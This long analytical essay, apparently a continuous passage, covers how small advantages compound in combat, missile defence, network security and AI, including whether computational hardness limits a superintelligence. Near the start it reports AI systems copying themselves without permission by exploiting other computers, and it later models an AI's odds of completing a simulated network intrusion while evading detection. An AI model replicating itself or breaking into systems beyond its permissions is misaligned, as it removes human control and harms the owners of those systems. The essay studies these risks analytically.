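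Both sides see a serious danger in AI systems that reproduce without human control. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this behavior had not yet evolved, but say it could make the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable criteria that regulators could use to decide when a system is capable enough of evolving to need such controls.

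Lo and Zhao's model suggests why control over reproduction matters. They show that selection can favour agents that help people, even at some cost to their own reproduction, if people then help those agents recover from failures. In a simple version, self-directed copies leave two copies each in a normal generation, and helpful ones leave 1.5. In one generation out of ten, a shared fault disables every copy, and people restore only the helpful ones. A line with no helpful copies grows fastest until the first fault, then disappears. If a fraction f of the copies in a line are helpful, its long-run growth rate is

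0.9 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 ln f,

which is highest when f is 0.4. Selection therefore favours a line in which 40% of the copies help people.

This result depends on people telling the two kinds apart. The fastest-growing line has no helpful copies if people mistakenly restore more than about 31% of the self-directed copies, or if more than that share can recover without human help. Lo and Zhao add that checking which agents deserve help takes effort but benefits everyone, so people may leave it to others.

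## Military competition

In a gun battle, a 1% advantage can compound within hours, because each unit one side loses can no longer shoot at the other. A gene variant with a 1% advantage takes hundreds of generations to spread through a population.

### Lanchester's equations

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described this process mathematically during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the result for aimed fire. Suppose R red units face G green ones. Each red unit destroys r green units per hour, and each green unit destroys g red ones, so

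dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides shows that

rR² − gG²

stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, green runs out of units first and red wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers, which gives the *square law* its name.

Lanchester had a different model for unaimed fire, such as artillery shelling an area at random. A shell is more likely to hit something when more enemy units are in the area, so each side's losses also depend on its own numbers. Red loses gRG units per hour and green loses rRG. The ratio of red's losses to green's is therefore always g/r, so rR − gG stays constant, which is the *linear law*.

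Suppose red and green each have 1,000 units and red is slightly more effective. The table shows how many units red has left when it has destroyed all of green's.

| Red's advantage in effectiveness | Survivors with aimed fire | Survivors with unaimed fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 1 |
| 2% | 140 | 20 |
| 10% | 301 | 91 |
| 50% | 577 | 333 |

With a 10% advantage, red at first destroys 1.1 green units for each unit it loses, whether fire is aimed or unaimed. The ratio stays at 1.1 with unaimed fire, because green becomes harder to hit as it shrinks, but rises with aimed fire as red comes to outnumber green. When aimed fire has reduced green to 500 units, red has 564 and is destroying 1.24 green units for each one it loses.

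Under the square law, a percentage increase in numbers adds more strength than the same percentage increase in effectiveness, because an additional unit both shoots and absorbs fire that would have hit another. If red has 5% more units, its strength rises by a factor of 1.05², or 1.1025, about the same as if each unit were 10% more effective. Under the linear law, 5% more units add only as much strength as 5% more effectiveness.

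When two armies exchange aimed fire until one is destroyed, the share of the stronger army that survives is roughly the square root of its edge, if the edge is small. Near a flat maximum, the loss of strength grows with the square of the error, so the square root can cancel the protection that flatness gives. MacKay gives a formula for dividing an army between fighting and support troops, where more support makes each fighter more effective but leaves fewer fighters. In the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, the Allies had about 0.8 support troops per fighter and the Germans about 0.5. If 0.8 was the best ratio, MacKay's formula implies that switching to 0.5 would have cut the Allies' strength by about 5%, although he gives 2%. In a fight to the end between two otherwise equal armies, that 5% would leave the better-organised one with 23% of its troops. If the other army made half the error, its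 strength would be only about 1.3% lower, but the better-organised army would still finish with 11% of its troops.

These calculations leave out luck. If hits instead occur at random, at the same average rates, and each side has 1,000 units, the side with a 10% advantage wins about 97% of battles. With a 2% advantage it wins about 65%, and with a 0.1% advantage about 51%. Luck averages out more in larger forces, as it does in longer chess matches, so with 100,000 units a side, the side with a 2% advantage would win almost every time.

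### Testing the equations on real battles

The battle of Iwo Jima in 1945 is the best-known success for the square law. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a 2022 analysis in which the law had an R² of 0.99, meaning it accounted for 99% of the variation in the data. But the linear law also reached 0.90, and the logarithmic law reached 0.94 even though it assumes that a side's losses depend only on its own numbers. Because several laws fit this one battle well, it is weak evidence for any of them.

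Researchers later obtained daily figures for two larger campaigns, the Ardennes and the 1943 battle of Kursk between German and Soviet forces. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that none of the three laws fitted either campaign particularly well, and that many different versions fitted about equally badly. When Lucas and Turkes combined soldiers, tanks and guns into one measure of strength, R² was about 0.1 for Kursk and 0.3 for the Ardennes, according to *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010). An early analysis of ten days of the Ardennes campaign had favoured the linear law, but *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) later rejected both the linear and square laws for that campaign.

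Lucas and a colleague, John Dinges, greatly improved the fit for Kursk by dividing the battle into four phases, according to whether the Germans were attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty ones, resisting a counterattack or withdrawing. R² rose to about 0.8 for all three laws. But predicting the average losses for each phase, without using daily force sizes, did just as well. The type of fighting on a given day therefore predicted the armies' losses much better than their size did.

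Lanchester's equations assume that more soldiers fire more shots, but Pincombe and colleagues found that from the fourth day at Kursk, the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day was unrelated to their troop numbers. A side's losses, however, rose with its own numbers. Commanders may have sent more troops where they expected heavier fighting, though Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the pattern. If commanders did so, it is hard to tell from daily records what an extra thousand soldiers would have achieved.

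The poor fit doesn't surprise MacKay, because armies rarely fight in one continuous mêlée and well-documented battles are usually a series of small engagements. The survivor figures therefore illustrate how an edge can compound but are not forecasts.

### Why armies stop before annihilation

A losing force usually tries to withdraw. Suppose green withdraws after losing 10% of its 1,000 units to a red force that is 10% more effective. Green has 900 units left and red has about 910. Most of red's 301-unit advantage would have come later in the battle, when green had too few units to shoot back effectively.

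Green can also use the pause to change how it fights. If it moves into better positions that make its units 20% more effective than before, it becomes the stronger side and, in a fight to the end, would destroy red and have about 230 units left. Spreading out and hiding also help, because an enemy that cannot see its targets has to use unaimed fire. If green's units occupy twice the area, random shells hit half as many of them.

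Red may be able to overcome a larger disadvantage by choosing when to fight. In MacKay's example, 1,000 units face 2,000 that are only a third as effective. Under the square law, the larger force wins with 1,000 units left. But if the smaller force can fight the larger one 1,000 units at a time, it destroys all 2,000 and keeps 577 of its own.

### How armies use what they have

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how militaries use their forces explains victory and defeat better than numbers or technology do. He calls the most effective methods the *modern system*. Under this system, soldiers use cover, spread out, move in small independent groups and rely on artillery and other arms to suppress enemy fire. Commanders defend in depth, keep reserves and concentrate troops at chosen points.

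According to Biddle, these methods have been essential since about 1918, because modern firepower destroys troops who move in the open. The methods also reduce the value of better weapons. Suppose red's weapons are 10% more effective, but green alone uses cover, which halves the hits it takes. Red is then 55% as effective as green, and if equal numbers fought to the end, green would keep about 67% of its force.

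Biddle's case studies include battles whose outcomes people would not have expected from the numbers and weapons involved. In March 1918, when most offensives ended in stalemate, the German army broke through British lines on the Somme with very few tanks. The British had put too many of their troops near the front. In July 1944 a British attack in Normandy, Operation Goodwood, failed to break through a deep German defence despite heavy bombing and many more tanks. Biddle also used computer simulations of a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War, in which American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis prepared their positions properly, even though the Americans kept their better equipment.

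He adds that standard measures of military capability predict outcomes no better than a coin toss. Before the Gulf War, the most accurate forecast of American casualties was too high by more than a factor of two, and most forecasts were too high by more than a factor of ten.

Other studies give numbers and wealth a larger role. *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) analysed battles from 1600 to 1973 and concluded that numerical superiority remained crucial throughout. Michael Beckley argues in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* that economic development is the main reason some countries field more effective forces. If so, skilful use of forces may partly be a result of wealth. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, notes that Biddle himself considers no approach to predicting outcomes proven and calls the record of predictions based on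 force employment "poor". An army's methods are hard to judge before a battle, and an analyst who judges them afterwards may give the winner too much credit.

The war in Ukraine has renewed the argument over whether new technology revolutionizes warfare. Biddle (2023), in *Why new tech hasn’t revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, argues that the fighting has evolved but that the case for radically transforming armed forces is weak. According to the Saltzman Institute's summary of his longer article, both sides adapted to new equipment in ways that greatly reduced its net effect. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, takes the opposite view in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), arguing that Ukraine is driving a change in military doctrine. A small technical edge could matter briefly under either view, though Biddle's implies that it will fade once the enemy adapts.

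### Where a small edge loses its value

Nuclear deterrence can turn part of military competition into an absolute goal. A country with a secure *second strike* can retaliate even after a surprise attack on its nuclear forces. Suppose it keeps four missile submarines at sea, any one of which could destroy 20 of the attacker's cities. If the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each submarine, independently of the others, it faces a 34% chance of retaliation. Better sonar that raises its chance of sinking each submarine to 92% only reduces the risk of retaliation to 28%. Few leaders would accept either risk, so the defender can deter an attack without matching the attacker's submarines or warheads.

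This slack is not guaranteed. If the attacker broke the code that all four submarines use to report their positions, it might find them all at once, and the calculation's assumption of independence would no longer hold. A missile defence could also stop some of the retaliation. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons have made retaliatory forces more vulnerable than many people assume.

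A potential attacker can more easily expect to succeed when deterrence does not include nuclear weapons. The US Army War College's *Innovation and Adaptation Lessons from the Russia-Ukraine War* notes that eight years of foreign security assistance to Ukraine and a modest training force there did not prevent Russia's invasion in 2022.

Uncertainty about relative strength can restrain both sides. Suppose each of two rival governments would gain 100 from a successful attack and lose 150 from a failed one, so each should attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. If one army is stronger by 2 points, and luck and unknown factors have a combined standard deviation of 10, the stronger side has a 58% chance of success and the weaker side has a 42% chance, so neither should attack. If the standard deviation were 2, the stronger side would have an 84% chance and a reason to attack.

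But uncertainty restrains only governments that recognise it. If the stronger side mistakenly believed its edge was 5 points, it would estimate its chance of winning at 69% and attack. In 1914, Europeans expected a short, decisive war. If they had foreseen four years of stalemate, they might not have fought.

Allies and territory give a defender time to recover from early losses. After the battle that left red with 301 survivors, about 320 fresh troops as effective as the destroyed green force would be enough to defeat them, so an ally a third the size of the original army could reverse the result. A country with room to retreat can buy time to raise new forces, as the Soviet Union did in 1941. France had no strategic reserve in 1940, as Churchill learned when he asked where it was.

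### Faster plans with AI

Faster decisions could let an army fire first. Suppose two equally effective forces have 1,000 units each, and each unit destroys 0.01 enemy units a minute. If one side fires for five minutes before the other can respond, it destroys 50 units. If the two then fight to the end under Lanchester's square law, that side finishes with about 312 survivors. A 10% advantage in effectiveness, without the head start, would leave it with slightly fewer.

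The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the second experiment, in 2025, planners matched aircraft and weapons to targets. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. Major General Robert Claude cautioned that the AI plans might not all be viable. The US Department of War reported that the software was about as accurate as people, and that changing one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

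The third experiment, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, showed a much larger difference in quality. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 48% of the human planners' plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best AI tool. The human planners took about 19 minutes, while AI systems could produce a plan in under a minute.

The US Air Force's comparison of AI tools with human planners favoured the tools in several ways. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers gave the human planners unfamiliar problems and deliberately put them under stress. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of this material for its software beforehand.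 None of the tools was ready for operational use.

A commander also needs only one workable plan. If each human plan independently has a 48% chance of being valid, there is an 86% chance that at least one of three will be valid. This narrows the gap to 97% from 49 percentage points to 11, provided that the commander can recognise the valid plan.

The advantage in speed may shrink as well. Generating plans is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan in the Air Force's framework. If each step took 19 minutes, cutting plan generation to one minute would shorten the process by only about 7%. Saving those 18 minutes could still be decisive against a missile launcher that is about to move, but would make little difference against a fixed target such as a bridge.

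These two experiments measured the speed and validity of plans, not which side would have won. DefenseScoop reports that a larger wargame in 2026 demonstrated that AI tools can significantly improve the Air Force's command and control, but this doesn't show that the tools change who wins. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the United States is using AI in its war against Iran to get targeting information to commanders faster. The effect of that speed on the war is hard to separate from the effects of American aircraft, weapons and intelligence.

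The value of these tools also depends on whether officers know when to reject their advice. An officer who accepted every plan from the best tool in the third Air Force experiment would carry out about three unworkable plans in every hundred. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified targets in a hypothetical military task, with help from an algorithm or a human analyst.

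## Attack and defence: what the last gap in a defence costs

An attacker who wants to escape nuclear retaliation has to sink every one of the defender's missile submarines, because a single surviving submarine can retaliate. Anyone who has to stop every attack in a series faces the same problem.

Let p be the *residual gap*, the small share of attacks that a near-complete defence still lets through. If attacks succeed or fail independently, the defence stops all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

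1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A defence that stops 99% of attacks has a 63% chance of letting through at least one of 100, while one that stops 99.9% has a 9.5% chance. Their success rates differ by only 0.9 of a percentage point, but the first lets through one attack in 100 and the second one in 1,000. An attacker needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of getting through the first defence and about 693 for the second. The share of attacks let through is therefore a better measure of such a defence than the share stopped.

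### Damage that adds up and damage that ruins

The value of the improvement depends on what a successful attack does. Suppose an enemy fires 100 rockets at a town, and each one that gets through causes $1 million of damage.

| Share of attacks stopped | Expected damage | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | 100% |
| 90% | $10 million | over 99.9% |
| 99% | $1 million | 63% |
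| 99.9% | $100,000 | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | $10,000 | 1.0% |

The first 90 percentage points save $90 million, while the step from 99% to 99.9% saves only $900,000, so the town might sensibly accept a 90% defence and spend the rest of its money on shelters. But if a single hit would destroy the town, a 90% defence is hardly better than none, and going from 99% to 99.9% cuts the risk of destruction by 54 percentage points.

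### Counting intercepted missiles

In March 2026, during Israel's war with Iran, the Israeli military said that Israel had intercepted about 92% of the more than 400 ballistic missiles Iran had fired, according to Kurdistan24's *Israel Says Iran Fired 400 Missiles, With 92% Intercepted*. That would leave about 32 missiles not intercepted, but the military counted only four "direct hits", as Lappin reports in *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles*. Cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, probably account for much of the difference.

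The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* later published a fuller count, which Arab48's *معطيات* (2026) summarises. Iran fired about 650 missiles in 40 days, and 77 of them, or 12%, hit something. The share was 5% in the first week, 23% in the fourth, 10% in the fifth and 27% in the last five days. These figures imply roughly 32 hits from 410 missiles in the first three weeks, so the military's 92% was apparently accurate for that period, though the rate fell afterwards.

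Israeli officers told *Haaretz* that they had not run short of interceptors, but that the length of the war had forced them to weigh the risk of hits against the need to save interceptors for later. An interceptor for Arrow 3, which destroys missiles above the atmosphere, costs about $3 million. Israel therefore also used David's Sling, which it had only recently adapted to ballistic missiles and which worked poorly against cluster warheads. The United States has a similar problem. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) reports Pentagon warnings about dwindling stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors. A residual gap measured at the start of a war may therefore understate the gap at the end.

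The rate also depends on which missiles the analyst counts. *Haaretz*'s total included dozens that fell in open areas and needed no interception. If there were 60 of these, the defence let through 77 of the other 590, or 13%. The choice of what to count matters much more for Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets. It reportedly disables 80–90% of the rockets it engages but only 40–45% of those launched, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). These figures imply that it engages about half the rockets, which makes sense if the others are heading for empty ground.

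Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 shows how much the share of missiles that fail to hit their targets can differ from the share that defences intercept. Of about 120 ballistic missiles, half failed on their own, about ten hit their targets, and perhaps another ten landed too far away to be counted. About 92% of the missiles launched failed to hit their targets, but the American Physical Society estimates that the defences intercepted only 60–80% of those that kept flying.

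### The same rate against nuclear warheads

The 77 missiles that got through in 2026 killed 24 people. A single nuclear warhead exploding over a major American city could kill a million, according to the American Physical Society. If ten nuclear warheads faced a defence with a 12% gap, there would be a 72% chance that at least one got through. Cutting that risk to 1% would require a gap of about 0.1%. The report concludes that a defence against nuclear missiles provides decisive protection "only once it is nearly perfect".

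Nuclear damage also increases with each warhead that gets through. An 88% chance of stopping each of ten warheads would reduce the expected number of explosions from ten to 1.2, which could save millions of lives. According to the report, governments may also value a limited defence for deterrence or bargaining. But a 72% chance of losing a city would do little to reassure a leader deciding whether to risk a nuclear war.

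The 88% would probably not carry over to intercontinental missiles either. Their warheads travel at more than seven kilometres a second, about seven times as fast as the rockets Iron Dome faces. They also spend most of their flight in space, where a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead and can serve as a decoy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* therefore argues that Israel's successes are no evidence that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, will work.

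### Layers that fail together

Defenders can shrink the gap by adding layers. If two layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, 1% of attacks get through both, and a third such layer reduces this to 0.1%.

Suppose instead that all the layers depend on one radar, which fails to recognise 5% of incoming missiles. Each layer still stops 90% on average, but two layers now let through about 5.3%. A third lowers this only to about 5.0%, because it cannot stop the missiles that the radar misses.

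America's main defence against intercontinental missiles, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, has 44 interceptors. In the 20 tests held since 1999, interceptors hit their targets 11 times. Operators would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. If each interceptor has an independent 55% chance of success, four will stop a warhead 96% of the time. Against ten warheads, however, there is still a 34% chance that at least one gets through. If the enemy also sent ten convincing decoys, the defence would have only about two interceptors for each object, and that chance would rise to 90%.

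Even these figures may be optimistic, because extra interceptors don't help if they share a design flaw or all chase the same decoy. In 2017 a Saudi Patriot battery fired five interceptors at one missile aimed at Riyadh's airport, and the American Physical Society cites evidence that the warhead flew over all of them and exploded at the airport. If each interceptor had an independent 80% chance of success, all five would miss only about once in 3,000 attempts, so a common cause is more plausible than bad luck.

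The American tests were also easier than a real attack. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background, and no test has involved several missiles arriving together. The Pentagon's testing office still considers the system able to stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures.

Failures that occur together can help the defender. Suppose a defence stops every attack on 99 days out of 100 and lets everything through on the other day. Its residual gap averages 1%, but if an attacker launches 100 attacks on a randomly chosen day, the chance that any succeed is only 1%. It would be 63% if each attack had an independent 1% chance of success. An attacker who knew when the defence was down, though, could get all 100 through.

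### Attackers who look for the gap

A defence that stops most missiles can still be weak against one type, as Iran's cluster missiles show. In the June 2025 war, only 3 of the 35 missiles that got through carried cluster warheads. In 2026, 61 of the 77 did, although the Israeli military estimated that most of the missiles launched had a single warhead. If that estimate is right, about 19% or more of the cluster missiles got through, compared with less than 5% of the others. Lappin explains that interceptors must destroy a cluster missile before it releases its bombs at an altitude of just under ten kilometres. An enemy that fired only cluster missiles would get a much larger share through than the overall 12%.

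Even a player that is superhuman on average can have such a weak point. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (first released in 2022), Wang and colleagues trained a program to defeat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. Human amateurs could beat the trained program, but it eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to defend KataGo: training it on positions that exposed the weakness, training it against a succession of new attackers, and changing the design of its neural network. Some worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, so fixing one weakness had not helped the defenders predict the next.

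### The weakest link

An attacker who can choose where to strike also changes the incentives of people who share a defence. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) studies shared goods whose amount depends on the smallest individual contribution. Varian applies the idea to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. He compares a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point with one whose strength depends on the builders' total effort.

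Suppose two firms share a network. The chance of a break-in is e^(−x), where x is the lower of the two firms' efforts, and each unit of effort costs a firm $1 million. A break-in would cost the first firm $100 million and the second $20 million. The second firm stops when another unit of effort would save it no more than $1 million, which leaves a 5% chance of a break-in. The first firm would prefer 1%, but extra effort on its part would not reduce the risk, because an intruder could still enter through the second firm.

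If security depended on total effort, the first firm would do all the work and reduce the risk to 1%. Under the weakest-link rule, the best outcome for the two firms together is a risk of 1.7%. Varian shows that a court could achieve this by setting the effort needed for that outcome as the standard of care and making any firm that falls below it pay for the other's losses.

When participants' costs differ, adding more participants makes a total-effort system more reliable because the group is more likely to include someone with low costs. However, it makes a weakest-link system less reliable. If each firm has a 2% chance of being careless, a network of 50 firms has a 64% chance of including at least one careless firm.

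Varian also considers an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's. In his model, the attacker gives up if the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is even slightly lower than the attacker's, but the defender must make its maximum effort if its ratio is slightly higher. This result is doubtful because, if extra effort brings the defender diminishing returns, the same formula gives the attacker increasing returns, so the attacker may do better with an all-out attack than the model suggests.

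### Repeated attacks on a simulated network

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 out of 10 attempts. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 51% in two independent attempts, 83% in five and 97% in ten.

Ten attempts are too few to establish the rate precisely, since three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about half the time.

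The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no active defenders or defensive software and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alerts. On a monitored network, the defender can benefit from repetition too, because an intruder has to evade the sensors at every step. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of triggering an effective response, only 19% of attacks would avoid triggering any. Combined with the 30% completion rate, this gives about a 6% chance of success per attempt, and about a 45% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

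This 45% holds only if the defenders learn nothing from the attempts they detect. If they close the route used in the first attempt, the second is less likely to succeed. A software company can also fix a flaw once and send the update to every customer, while an attacker who relied on that flaw has to find another. But the update protects only customers who install it. If 99% of a company's 1,000 computers have installed it, ten are still vulnerable, and an intruder may need only one.

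### When more effort favours the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that when both sides invest more, for example in finding flaws, the attacker often benefits at first and the defender later.

One of their models concerns *zero-days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about but the defender does not. Suppose a system has N flaws. Each unit of effort finds one, and the two sides search independently. If the attacker makes effort A and the defender makes effort D, with neither exceeding N, the attacker can expect to hold

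A × (N − D)/N

zero-days. The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any one of them. With 100 flaws, the formula gives these results.

| Flaws found by the defender | Expected zero-days if the attacker finds as many | Attacker's effort for one expected zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
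| 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | impossible |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero-days. Later, few flaws remain that the defender hasn't found. When the defender goes from finding 90% of flaws to finding 99%, the share left open falls by a factor of ten, so the attacker has to search ten times as much to find a zero-day.

If one flaw is enough for a ruinous attack, the defender gets most of the benefit from finding the last few flaws. In a system with 100 flaws, an attacker who finds ten has a 67% chance of holding at least one zero-day (a flaw the defender hasn't found) when the defender has found 90, and a 10% chance when the defender has found 99. If the attacker also finds 99, its chance is 99%, even though it would hold only about one zero-day on average.

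The model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search. In practice programmers keep adding them, so defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws defenders find, which would make defensive searching nearly useless. Garfinkel and Dafoe reply that this may be true when search effort is low but cannot remain true once the defender has found most of the flaws. They add that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender. They therefore think the tools' short-term effect is ambiguous, but expect defenders to benefit if the tools eventually find most flaws.

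Their other main model is of an invasion. Suppose an army could cross a border at ten places, and at most 10,000 troops per side can usefully fight at each. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes, which is a simpler assumption than Lanchester's laws. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly.

Suppose a defender divides its troops equally among ten crossings, each defender can stop two attackers, and at most 10,000 attackers can fight at each crossing. If each side has 10,000 troops, the attacker sends all of them to one crossing, loses 2,000 to the 1,000 defenders there, and gets 8,000 through. With 30,000 on each side, it attacks three crossings and gets 12,000 through. With 50,000, every crossing has 5,000 defenders, enough to stop all the attackers who can fight there, so nobody gets through. France's Maginot Line, a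 chain of border fortifications, left the Belgian border uncovered, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

In both models, a fully defended point is safe, and the defender can eventually cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the second condition holds for missile defence, because interceptors sometimes miss and a very large number of them would get in one another's way. Suppose each interceptor has an independent 80% chance of stopping its target, and the defender fires two at every missile. Each missile then has a 4% chance of getting through, so an attack by 25 missiles produces one hit on average. If both sides build ten times as many, 250 missiles face 500 interceptors and ten get through on average, although the gap is still 4%. Defensive drones might do better, since they could hover around a target and attack several incoming drones in turn,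 but it is uncertain whether they could cover all the surrounding airspace.

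## Does computational intractability limit a superintelligence's advantage?

Encryption can shrink a defence's remaining gap almost to zero. An attacker who can only guess a 128-bit key has to try half of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys on average. At a billion billion guesses a second, that would take about 5 trillion years, and a computer a million times faster would still need about 5 million years.

Adams suggests building obstacles around AI out of computationally hard problems. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about what a superintelligence could do, because "intelligence" has no technical definition, whereas the theory of hard problems applies to every solver, however intelligent. He also expects hard problems to arise so often in ordinary tasks that they would constrain an AI even if nobody built the obstacles.

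### The case for a small advantage

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam made a similar argument more than a decade earlier in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He argued that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. His main example is chemistry. The Schrödinger equation describes exactly how electrons behave, but solving it means keeping track of every possible arrangement of all the electrons. One unit of table salt has 28 electrons. Even on a coarse grid with 1,000 positions for each electron, a computer would have to store 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

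Chemists therefore use approximations, which can be slow too. Suppose a rough method takes one minute for 100 electrons, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method takes 100 minutes for the same 100 electrons, and its running time grows with the fourth power. For 10,000 electrons, the rough method would take about two years and the accurate one about 19,000 years, although computer scientists would class both as efficient.

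*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who argues that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who push forward the boundary of such problems need not worry about a lack of work. Silicon Reckoner's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* criticizes popular reports on AI in mathematics for often leaving out such limits on computers, including a theorem that no program can settle every question in first-order logic.

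None of these writers sets out every step from hard problems to weak AI. *Complexity no Bar to AI* fills in the missing ones, roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
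5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent therefore has only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do too.
8. The arrival of intelligent AI agents will therefore change little in the long run.

The essay accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes each of the first five.

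The list combines two claims that need separate evidence: that an AI's advantage in ability would be small, and that small advantages have small effects. Someone might accept that a new chess engine could be only slightly better than the best existing one, and still expect it to win the championship. Someone else might think that an AI could design far better bridges, but that this would matter little because existing bridges already do their job.

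### Hard in theory and hard in practice

Good programs have solved travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities exactly, including a tour of 81,998 Korean bars. Yet Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can't solve all problems, computer scientist says* (2023) states that a problem with a few hundred points would take years on a supercomputer. Checking every route would take far longer than that, but these programs don't need to.

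Planning programs have had similar successes. Some translate a planning problem into a long logical formula and search for values that make it true, a task that is NP-hard in general. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a program by the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen that solved a satellite-scheduling problem with 989,250 possible actions. The formula had almost 20 million variables, and the program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting translation time.

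A solver can also exploit what it knows about a particular problem. Any method that sorts a list only by comparing pairs of items needs a number of comparisons that grows faster than the length of the list. But a teacher sorting exam papers by marks from 0 to 100 can put each paper straight into one of 101 piles.

These examples don't show that every important problem is easy in practice. A student of complexity theory, lazygraduatestudent, debated the essay online with its author, gwern. The student accepted that worst-case results can mislead but replied that many problems are hard in practice too. The student's example was working out who would win from a random Go position with perfect play, which even a computer the size of the galaxy might not manage before the end of the universe. Gwern answered that random Go positions don't come up naturally.

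Encryption is a clearer case because its designers deliberately make typical instances hard to solve. An attacker can still avoid the hard problem by stealing the key or planting a device that records the message as someone types it. To lazygraduatestudent, this shows that an AI would not be omnipotent and that people would know what to guard. Gwern found little comfort in this because real systems have many weaknesses besides the encryption. A message is then only as secret as the weakest part of the system protecting it, and a mathematical proof about the encryption doesn't cover the other parts.

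Chemistry lies somewhere in between. Naam listed protein folding among the problems scientists had worked on for decades. AlphaFold 2, from the AI company DeepMind, later predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately without simulating their electrons. It had learned from shapes scientists had already measured, so its success is weaker evidence about molecules for which such data don't exist.

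*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* takes a middle position, arguing that a decent plan is often easy to find but that the work required can grow exponentially as the standard rises. In the comments below it, its author mostly agreed with Gwern and described complexity as "a soft limit in some circumstances".

### The same limits, unequal performance

Complexity theory describes how running time grows with problem size. It leaves out the speed of the computer and the quality of the program, so two agents facing the same growth can still differ greatly in what they can do. How much a faster computer helps depends on the type of growth. The table shows the largest problem an agent could solve with more computing power if it could previously solve problems up to size 100.

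| Steps needed for size n | With 1,000 times the computing power | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 3,160 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| n⁴ | 560 | 3,160 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 172 | 245 |
| 2ⁿ | 110 | 120 |

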